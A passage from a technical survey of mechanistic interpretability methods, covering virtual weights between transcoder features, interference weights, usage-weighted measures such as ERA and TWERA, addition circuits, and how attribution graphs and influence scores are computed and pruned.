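Software extracted the groups, but people decided which ones represented a country, word or relation, using rules that differed by task. The country task used selected components and their common features, the translation task used merged components and their common features, and the verb task used merged components specific to each prompt. The researchers chose some of these rules because the rules improved steering, so the success rates partly reflect the search for groups that steer well.

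Deng and colleagues reply that the choice was relatively simple once they had the ranking, and that an algorithm could make it instead. For each concept or relation, the algorithm would take the highest-impact components that overlap across all the relevant prompts and keep the features they share. This would also remove the need for feature labels. They propose the algorithm for future work, so it is unclear how much of the 96% it would preserve.

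They also acknowledge that the datasets are small. The number of combinations grows quickly as concepts are added, so testing every exchange becomes impractical. Testing only a sample would give a less complete picture of how the groups combine. They consider their examples representative and expect the method to work in other domains.

Gemma 2 2B performs all three tasks perfectly without intervention. Besides animal taxonomy, the researchers tried Spanish verb conjugation and facts about Nobel Prize winners, but the model was not accurate enough at either. Leaving these out is reasonable, because steering can't reliably produce answers that the model doesn't know. The results therefore apply to short answers the model already knows well. Even among these, the researchers could not reliably exchange the groups from the verb task, despite the model's perfect accuracy on it.

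## Virtual weights between features

In Deng and colleagues' graphs, an edge means only that two features fire together on a prompt. A table of virtual weights would in principle describe the direct connections between features on every prompt, but many of its large entries have no effect on what the model does.

### From the residual stream to a weight

Dunefsky and colleagues derive the weight from the fact that layers only add to the residual stream. Take a transcoder feature $t$ in layer $l'$, with encoder vector $e_t$ and bias $b_t$. Before the nonlinear function, its input on some token is

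$$h_t = e_t \cdot x^{\text{mid}}_{l'} + b_t.$$

Since $x^{\text{mid}}_{l'}$ is a sum that includes every earlier MLP's output, the MLP in an earlier layer $l$ contributes $e_t \cdot \text{MLP}_l$. If the transcoder for layer $l$ is accurate, its features can stand in for the MLP's output, and apart from a constant bias term

$$e_t \cdot \text{MLP}_l \approx \sum_s a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The factor in brackets is the virtual weight, $V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$.

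The sum is approximate for two reasons. It omits whatever the transcoder fails to predict. The model also rescales the stream before each layer by a factor that varies from token to token, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after rescaling. The factor is the same for every input to a feature on a given token, so it doesn't affect which input is largest. The weight covers only the direct route on one token, not routes through other features or attention heads.

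In a CLT, a target in layer $\ell_t$ can only read what arrived before its own layer's MLP, so Ameisen and colleagues sum the decoder vectors from the source's layer $\ell_s$ up to the layer just before the target:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t.$$

Suppose a feature in layer 3 writes $(1,0)$ to layer 3, $(0.5,1)$ to layer 4 and $(0,2)$ to layer 5, and the target reads at layer 5 with encoder vector $(1,-1)$. The first two vectors add up to $(1.5,1)$, and the dot product of this sum with the encoder vector gives a weight of $0.5$. The vector written to layer 5 doesn't count because it is added after the target reads. The layer 3 vector alone would give a weight of $1$, but the layer 4 vector contributes $-0.5$.

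Decoder similarity compares what two features write, while a virtual weight measures how strongly the later feature reads what the earlier one writes. Suppose a transcoder feature reads $(1,0,0)$ and writes $(0,0,1)$. An earlier feature that writes $(1,0,0)$ has a virtual weight of 1 and a decoder similarity of 0 with it. These values are swapped for an earlier feature that writes $(0,0,1)$. Virtual weights can therefore represent the step that decoder similarity missed, where an MLP turns one direction into another.

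### Interpreting features without their examples

Taking the same product between a feature's encoder vector and every token's embedding shows how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames.

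Dunefsky and colleagues tested how useful this kind of information is in blind case studies, where they tried to work out what a randomly chosen feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. They could look at weights and at activations on prompts, but not at the words in those prompts. In one study, the target feature fired strongly on a token where the main contributions came from features with semicolons at the top of their de-embeddings. Earlier tokens contributed through features for years, for an opening bracket, and through a feature that had large virtual weights from two surname features. They guessed that the target fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the examples that activated it most confirmed the guess.

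The guess relied on activations to determine which connections to follow, and then on weights to determine what each contributing feature meant.

Dunefsky and colleagues' second test used GPT-2 Small's known tendency to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a two-digit number above 37. They ran the prompt with all 100 possible starting years and picked out the layer 10 features whose activations varied most. They then found the first-layer features with the largest fixed connections to these through one attention head. The top tokens for those first-layer features included two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens. The layer 10 features fire on years in a certain range and raise the logits of later years.

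A few of these features recovered most of the model's performance, while the same approach required many more neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised all the year tokens about equally. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original model.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) introduces WeightLens, a method that automates this kind of reading. It treats a connection as meaningful only if it is an outlier, for example more than three standard deviations from the average for connections to earlier features. WeightLens takes candidate tokens from these outliers, runs them through the model, and keeps those that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, its descriptions were at least as good as those of existing methods that rely on a dataset and another language model. It cannot describe features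 that depend on context, and the need to test candidates in the model suggests that even outlying weights can mislead.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares SAE features with the model's embeddings, its output weights and the next layer's attention weights, then tests the resulting predictions by ablation. It finds a group of features that specialise in steering the next layer's attention, a role that $d_s \cdot e_t$ cannot capture. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the fixed weights of CLTs to look for circuits in vision transformers, partly to avoid running attribution over large datasets.

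### Why large weights can be meaningless

Superposition creates nonzero virtual weights between unrelated features. Suppose a model stores five features in two dimensions, evenly spaced at the corners of a pentagon, and a later layer only has to copy each one. If the layer reads each feature along the same direction it was written, the virtual weight from a feature to its own copy is 1. But the weights to the copies of its two neighbours are 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and those to the other two are −0.81. Copying doesn't require these extra connections. The model can still work with them because a bias of −0.31 keeps the neighbours' copies inactive as long as only one feature is active, with activation 1.

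The number of pairs makes the problem worse. Even if all the vectors pointed in random directions, a feature compared with 10 million others would have about six weights more than five standard deviations from zero. An outlier test such as WeightLens's would accept all of them, and only the later check on real activations could remove them.

Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a feature in an 18-layer language model that makes the model say the name of a game. Many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games, though the list included another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee.

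They then checked whether this was typical by sampling 1,000 features and recording which connected pairs ever fired together over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together. They regard this as suggestive but not conclusive, because these pairs might fire together in other text. The test is even less informative for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may itself be the reason that two features never fire together.

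*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports a clearer case. The model is a one-layer transformer trained on text that includes capitalised words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight on the direct route from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly trained transcoder cannot be the cause.

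Their definition of interference covers any virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions, not only weights between features that never fire together. By that definition, a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is interference. The largest weights of a feature that fires on Chinese text were helpful and easy to interpret, but those of a feature that fires on the ends of French words connected it to tokens in Arabic script. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note with preliminary results, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) also found real and interference weights of similar size in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. In a simpler toy model, the same weights were real in two training runs with different random seeds, but the interference weights were unrelated.

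### Weighting connections by use

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the connection gets used. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, averages the source's contribution over the tokens of a corpus, counting only tokens where the target is active:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}.$$

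Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer to weight each token by how strongly the target fires. The result is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

Suppose that on four tokens the source has activations $(2,0,4,0)$, the target has $(1,0,3,0)$, and the virtual weight is 0.5. For ERA, the source averages $6/4 = 1.5$ over the four tokens, all of it where the target is active, so the result is 0.75. For TWERA, the products of the activations average $14/4 = 3.5$ and the target averages 1, which gives $3.5 \times 0.5 = 1.75$. Adding four tokens on which neither feature fires would halve the ERA and leave the TWERA unchanged, because TWERA describes the source's typical contribution when the target is active, however rare that is. Here is the same calculation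 for some other invented pairs:

| Source | Target | Weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 4, 0) | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| (2, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (40, 0, 40, 0) | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 3) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 1, 3) | −1 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

The two features with a weight of 2 between them never fire together, so both measures remove that connection. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense. The other game feature and the frisbee feature stayed near the top.

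The pair with a weight of only 0.05 has a higher TWERA than the pair with a weight of 0.5 because its source fires strongly. Ameisen and colleagues observed the same effect in practice, where many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. They conclude that TWERA depends heavily on co-activation and does more than remove interference.

In this example the high rank is arguably correct, since $0.05 \times 40$ adds 2 to the target's input. But almost no virtual weight is exactly zero, so two features that often fire together for some other reason, such as a shared topic, will usually get an edge whose strength partly reflects the topic. A TWERA graph is therefore partly a co-activation graph, although the weight still gives each edge a direction and a sign.

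TWERA also depends on the corpus, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues object to it for this reason. The dependence may not matter to someone who wants to know how the model handles ordinary text. It is a problem if the aim is to describe the model on all inputs, because a connection that ordinary text never uses could still matter on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

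### Suppressed features

The last two rows of the table are examples of inhibition. In both, other features supply an input of 3 to the target on every token, and the source has a weight of −1. A source with activation 2 lowers the target from 3 to 1, and ERA and TWERA both give a negative edge. A source with activation 4 lowers the input to −1, which silences the target. The two features then never fire together, so both measures are zero and the edge disappears, even though this source alone determines where the target fires.

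Turner and colleagues get round this by asking what the target would do without the connection. If $f$ is the target's activation, $h$ its input, $a_s$ the source's activation and $w$ the weight, they compute

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(h - a_s w).$$

The silenced target has $f = 0$, $h = -1$ and $a_s w = -4$. Removing the connection would raise its input from $-1$ to $3$. If the threshold is below $3$, then $\Delta f = -3$ on each of the two tokens.

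Inhibition was essential for one feature in a one-layer model, which fires on line breaks in blocks of program code. The line-break token itself had only a weak positive weight to the feature, ranked well below many others. The largest positive weights came from token positions, but position input arriving through attention cancelled almost all of their variation. Attention raised the feature's input by similar amounts on line breaks and on other whitespace, and strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens stopped it from firing there. A graph that kept only pairs of features that fire together would omit these negative weights, which explain why the feature is specific to line breaks.

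### The addition graph

Ameisen and colleagues had more success with unweighted virtual weights when they restricted the features to one task. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer model on 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b range from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least 10 prompts. Their interactive graph for the 18-layer model contains 2,931 features. They could plot each feature's activation for every pair of numbers, which fully describes what the feature does on these prompts.

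The graph has three main kinds of feature. "Add" features detect a property of one number, such as a final digit of 6. They connect to "lookup table" features, which fire on a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. These connect to "sum" features, which represent a property of the answer, such as a final digit of 5. Each kind exists in more and less precise versions, and some features directly raise the logits of matching answers. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last few layers. The same chain appears in the attribution graph for the single prompt 36+59, so the global graph extends that circuit from one sum to the whole range of sums.

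The middle step is necessary because a feature's input is a sum of contributions. Suppose a feature got its input straight from the two numbers, as $u(a) + v(b)$ plus a bias, and call this $h(a,b)$. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4),$$

since both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" needs both terms on the left to be positive. At least one on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also fire on 1+3 or 2+4. A lookup table feature avoids the problem by responding to one combination. A sum feature can then collect several of these, say 6+9 and 7+8 for a final digit of 5.

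Restricting the features helped for several reasons. It removed features for unrelated subjects, which could only have interference weights with arithmetic features. It also left far fewer pairs that could have a large weight by accident, since 2,931 features form about 4.3 million pairs, while the 10 million features of the largest CLT for this model would form about 50 trillion. And unlike TWERA, the filter applies to each feature separately, so it keeps an inhibitory pair if each feature is active on enough of the sums, even if the two are never active on the same one.

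The same leniency lets some interference through, because two arithmetic features may have a large weight between them even if they never fire on the same sum. Ameisen and colleagues judge most edges to be interpretable but give no count. Addition is also an unusually favourable case because its inputs, unlike sentences about China, are few enough to list in full, and each has a known right answer. During the study, the features were active on only a narrow set of prompts, so the graph doesn't show whether a lookup table feature has a different role in, say, a table of prices.

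The three kinds of feature have an advantage over Deng and colleagues' groups as candidate modules because the weights suggest how each kind acts on the next. Features of the same kind have similar functions, but they don't form connected components. A smaller path, such as the one for final digits, is closer to something one could remove as a unit.

### How much is left without interference

Researchers studying a whole model would have to remove the interference without the help of a narrow task. Turner and colleagues tried this on their one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total. The model has no rescaling step, so these weights, together with the transcoder's error, reproduce its computation exactly.

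They gave each weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove the weight, and it is negative for harmful weights. It comes closest to the quantity of interest but is expensive to compute. Effectiveness is cheaper and estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output token with probability $p$, it is

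$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why the connection from "IN" to "utions" matters so little. Other routes through the model suppress "utions", which keeps $p$ close to zero. If $p$ is 0.0001, the factor is about 2,500 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. This weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which all led to plausible capitalised continuations. Turner and colleagues consider ERA and TWERA proxies for effectiveness and found that a modified version of expected attribution gave similar scores.

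Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by size instead raised the loss much more, so effectiveness is a better guide to which weights are dispensable.

The remaining connections are still too dense to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. For the weights from "IN", effectiveness varied continuously, with no gap between used and unused connections, so any groups in a graph built from these weights would depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better score would not help much,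 and that progress requires basic units other than tokens and transcoder features.

An alternative is to train for sparse connections from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most weights are zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and ablating the circuits' few nodes severely impaired performance. But at a given model size, sparser weights make the model less capable. Turner and colleagues also cite Drori's replication of this work, which found that some of the circuits were easy to interpret but unfaithful to the model's computation. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and train a CLT with most of its virtual weights masked, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

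## How attribution graphs are computed

Ameisen and colleagues were able to interpret virtual weights once they restricted them to addition problems. Restricting the analysis to a single prompt leaves even fewer features to consider, because a feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing, however large its weights. The next step is to calculate how much each active feature contributed to the output, and through which paths.

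### Gradients through SAE features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such graphs from ordinary SAEs. They used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and trained SAEs on its residual stream and on the output of every attention and MLP layer. At each of these places, the activation vector is

$$x = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b + \epsilon,$$

where $b$ is a bias and $\epsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, between 1% and 15% of the variance. Because of $\epsilon$ the equation is exact, so one can put the right-hand side into the model in place of $x$ without changing its output. Every feature activation and every error at every token then becomes a node.

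To measure a node's importance, Marks and colleagues compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using a metric $m$ like $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when they run the model on one prompt but give the node the value it has on the other:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

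Computing each node's effect exactly takes a separate run per node. The approximation multiplies the change in a node's activation by its gradient, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all nodes. If a feature for plural subjects goes from 0 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.4 = 2.

A gradient can give a wrong estimate of an effect when the response isn't linear. Suppose $m = \max(0, a-1)$ and $a$ goes from 0 to 3. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is 0, but the true effect is 2. Averaging the gradient at ten points between 0 and 3 gives an estimate of about 2. This method, called integrated gradients, takes more compute, but Marks and colleagues use it because the single-gradient method underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

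An edge from $u$ to $d$ combines the effect of $u$ on $d$ with the effect of $d$ on the metric:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

An edge between the residual stream at one layer and the next would double-count effects that pass through the attention or MLP nodes in between, so the method subtracts them. It then discards nodes and edges that fall below chosen thresholds.

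They tested the resulting circuits on subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose between "do" and "does". For a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's score and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every node at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to reach half. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because some of those nodes are errors, each of which is a whole vector. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. The measurement starts at layer 2 because earlier nodes mostly handle particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

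A graph small enough to read explains much less of the model's behavior. The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuit still makes sense, since some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the clause, and later ones promote the matching verb form.

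The graphs also proved useful for editing models, through a method called SHIFT. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession. Ablating these raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Yin and colleagues later used SHIFT as the baseline in their experiment. SHIFT tests the choice of nodes, however, and hardly depends on the edges.

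The edges are the weaker part of the method. Edges that pass through an MLP are gradients that can change with the input, a problem transcoders were designed to avoid.

### Making the model linear on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues begin by replacing each MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction. This replacement model approximates the original poorly. On prompts that the 18-layer model completes correctly but without great confidence, the version with the largest CLT predicts the same most likely next token only about half the time. Reconstruction errors build up because errors in one layer distort the input to the next.

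For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's reconstruction at each token. They add these differences back as constants, which become the error nodes. They also freeze two kinds of quantity at the values recorded during that run:

- the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier token
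- the normalisation denominators, by which the model rescales the stream before each layer

Attention patterns and normalization denominators normally depend nonlinearly on the activations. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head only multiplies a vector by a matrix and a constant. With both fixed, the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is each feature's activation threshold.

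The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on this prompt because the error nodes add back whatever the CLT gets wrong. The match would be exact even with an untrained CLT, but the error nodes would then account for nearly all of the computation.

### The edge formula

In the resulting graph, edges lead into features and output tokens but not into token embeddings or errors, so each path starts at a token embedding or an error.

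Let the source feature $s$ be at layer $\ell_s$ and token position $c_s$, and the target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}\; e_t.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_s$ | The source's activation on this prompt |
| $d_s^{\,\ell}$ | The decoder vector that the source writes to layer $\ell$ |
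| $J_{c_s,\ell\,\to\,c_t,\ell_t}$ | How a vector added at the source's position and layer $\ell$ affects the stream at the target's position and layer |
| $e_t$ | The target's encoder vector |

The sum stops before layer $\ell_t$, as it does for virtual weights. $J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, which Ameisen and colleagues compute with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators held constant. The derivatives exclude paths through the MLPs because features and errors already represent the MLPs' outputs.

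$J$ is a sum over all paths from the source's position to the target's. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head $h$. The head multiplies the vector by its attention weight $\alpha_h$ and by a fixed matrix $OV_h$, which determines what the head reads and writes. If the residual stream is the only path between two features on the same token, and one ignores the rescaling, $J$ is the identity matrix and the edge is the source's activation times the virtual weight.

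Take the prompt "The capital city of China is" and suppose a China feature on the token "China" has activation 4 and writes $(1,0)$. One head attends from "is" to "China" with weight 0.6, and its matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1.5)$. A feature on "is" reads $(0,1)$. The edge is

$$4 \times 0.6 \times 1.5 = 3.6.$$

On another prompt, the same head might give "China" an attention weight of only 0.1, and the edge would shrink to 0.6. The virtual weight between the two features is zero, so a graph of virtual weights would omit this connection.

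### Incoming edges add up

At any position, the residual stream is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and errors, each of which arrived by linear steps. The dot product with $e_t$ splits this sum into one contribution per source. The target's pre-activation, which is its input before the threshold, is therefore

$$h_t = e_t \cdot x_{c_t,\ell_t} = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

Suppose the feature on "is" receives 3.6 from the China feature, 1.2 from a token embedding, −0.6 from another feature and 0.8 from an error node. Its pre-activation is the sum of these, 5.0. The earlier graphs can't break down a pre-activation this way, because correlations and cosines don't add up to it.

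A source's contribution can still differ from the effect of removing it. If the threshold is 2, removing the China feature lowers the input to 1.4, so the target shuts off and its activation falls by 5, not 3.6. Removing the source that contributes 0.8 lowers the target's activation by 0.8, because the target stays above its threshold.

In practice, software computes all the edges into a target at once. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, the software places the target's encoder vector in the stream at the point where the target reads, then runs a backward pass with the nonlinearities frozen. The weight of the edge from each source is the dot product of the gradient at that source with the source's output vector. This takes one backward pass per target, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. To fit the graphs in memory, that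 study attributed back from only the 7,500 most influential features.

Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier used a greedy search. Starting from the output, their algorithm extended each path by one step, kept the $N$ paths with the largest attributions, and repeated. It then merged the surviving paths into a graph. This search can miss a feature that acts through many individually weak paths. Ameisen and colleagues instead rank each node by its total influence over all paths.

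### Influence over all paths

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with $A_{ts}$ for the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The matrix product $A^2$ contains the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

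$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series is finite because edges only run forwards, so no path can be longer than the model is deep. When the graph has several output tokens, the method averages their rows in $B$, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

A toy graph has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The output logit takes 0.6 of its input from $f_1$, 0.3 from $f_2$ and 0.1 from an error node. All of $f_1$'s input comes from the prompt, but only half of $f_2$'s does, and the rest is error. The influence of the prompt on the logit is then

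$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.75,$$

and the influence of the errors is $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The two add up to 1 because every path traced back from the logit ends at either the prompt or an error.

Taking absolute values discards the sign of each contribution. If one source contributes 5 to a feature and another contributes −4, the net input is 1, but the method assigns them shares of 5/9 and 4/9. Influence therefore measures how much a node is involved, regardless of sign, so two sources both rank highly even if their large contributions cancel.

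### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the logit that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. It equals the sum of $B_{\text{logit},e}$ over all embedding nodes $e$, which is 0.75 in the toy graph.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node with inputs, it takes the fraction that doesn't come directly from errors, then averages these fractions with each node weighted by its influence on the logit. In the toy graph the fractions are 0.9 for the logit, 1 for $f_1$ and 0.5 for $f_2$. If the logit itself has weight 1, the score is

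$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6 + 0.3} \approx 0.87.$$

Completeness is more lenient because it gives partial credit for a path that is explained near the output but starts from an error. The difference matters when comparing types of transcoder. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

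| Replacement model, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Per-layer transcoders need longer chains of features, and each extra step can introduce more error. If 80% of every node's input came from non-error nodes, 64% would remain after two steps but only 41% after four. This should produce a gap in replacement scores but almost none in completeness scores. The table covers one prompt, but averages over 260 prompts also favoured the CLT, and changing the type of transcoder improved the scores more than adding features did. Neither score measures whether the model itself uses the shorter chains.

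Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, on the same 100 prompts. Each CLT had 32,768 features per layer, and they differed in how they chose which ones to activate:

| How the CLT chooses active features | Active per token | Variance not reconstructed | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
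| The 10 strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The strongest across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| The 360 strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the errors. A higher score can therefore come from having more active features as well as from a more accurate graph, so the safest comparison is between CLTs with equal numbers of active features. With the total fixed at 360 active features, letting the CLT distribute them across layers raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by only 0.008.

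Errors are also unevenly spread across layers. With 10 features in every layer, Zhuo and colleagues' CLT missed more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19, but less than 4% in the last layer. Unusual text increases the errors. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

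### Pruning

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence. They recompute influence within the smaller graph and score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. They then keep the edges that make up about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

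To measure what pruning loses, they count removed nodes as errors. If pruning removed $f_2$ from the toy graph, the replacement score would fall from 0.75 to 0.60, because all of $f_2$'s contribution would now count as unexplained. For a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to finish an acronym, the trade-off looks like this:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
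| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default is a hand-chosen compromise between keeping important paths and producing a readable graph. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also keeps 80% of node influence, but only 95% of edge influence. Groups of features in a pruned graph therefore depend partly on the cutoff, as they did in the co-activation graphs.

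### Why attention looked where it did

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but the graph then can't explain those patterns. It shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. For some prompts, the reason for that movement is the entire explanation of the model's output.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the output "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting step, in which the model finds that name because "Aunt" came before it. Researchers already understood this mechanism, called induction, in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may even be a step backwards in this case.

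A multiple-choice question causes the same problem. The model is asked when World War II ended and answers "B", the option for 1945. The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the list of options. It does not show why the model attended to B rather than A or C, and therefore how it recognised the right year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover these cases. A head decides how much token $q$ should attend to token $k$ by computing a score from the residual stream at both positions. If an SAE expresses each stream vector as a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

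$$\text{score}(q,k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(q)\,f_j(k)\;d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each head has a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$, which determines the weight between a feature on the query token $q$ and a feature on the key token $k$. If the query feature has activation 2, the key feature has activation 3, and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and two tokens, so Kamath and colleagues rank the pairs by the size of their contributions and look at the largest.

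One also has to know which heads matter for a given edge. A CLT makes this hard, because an edge may pass through many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore used an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge involves more than one head in sequence. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge, which they call its head loading, is

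$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(d_t^\top O_hV_h\,d_s\big)\,\alpha_h,$$

where $O_hV_h$ is the head's fixed matrix and $\alpha_h$ its attention from the target's token to the source's. The price is that edges through MLPs are gradients again, as in Marks and colleagues' graphs, and may hold only near the prompt at hand. Kamath and colleagues also tried methods that add separate features for the attention layers, but these let more error build up across layers.

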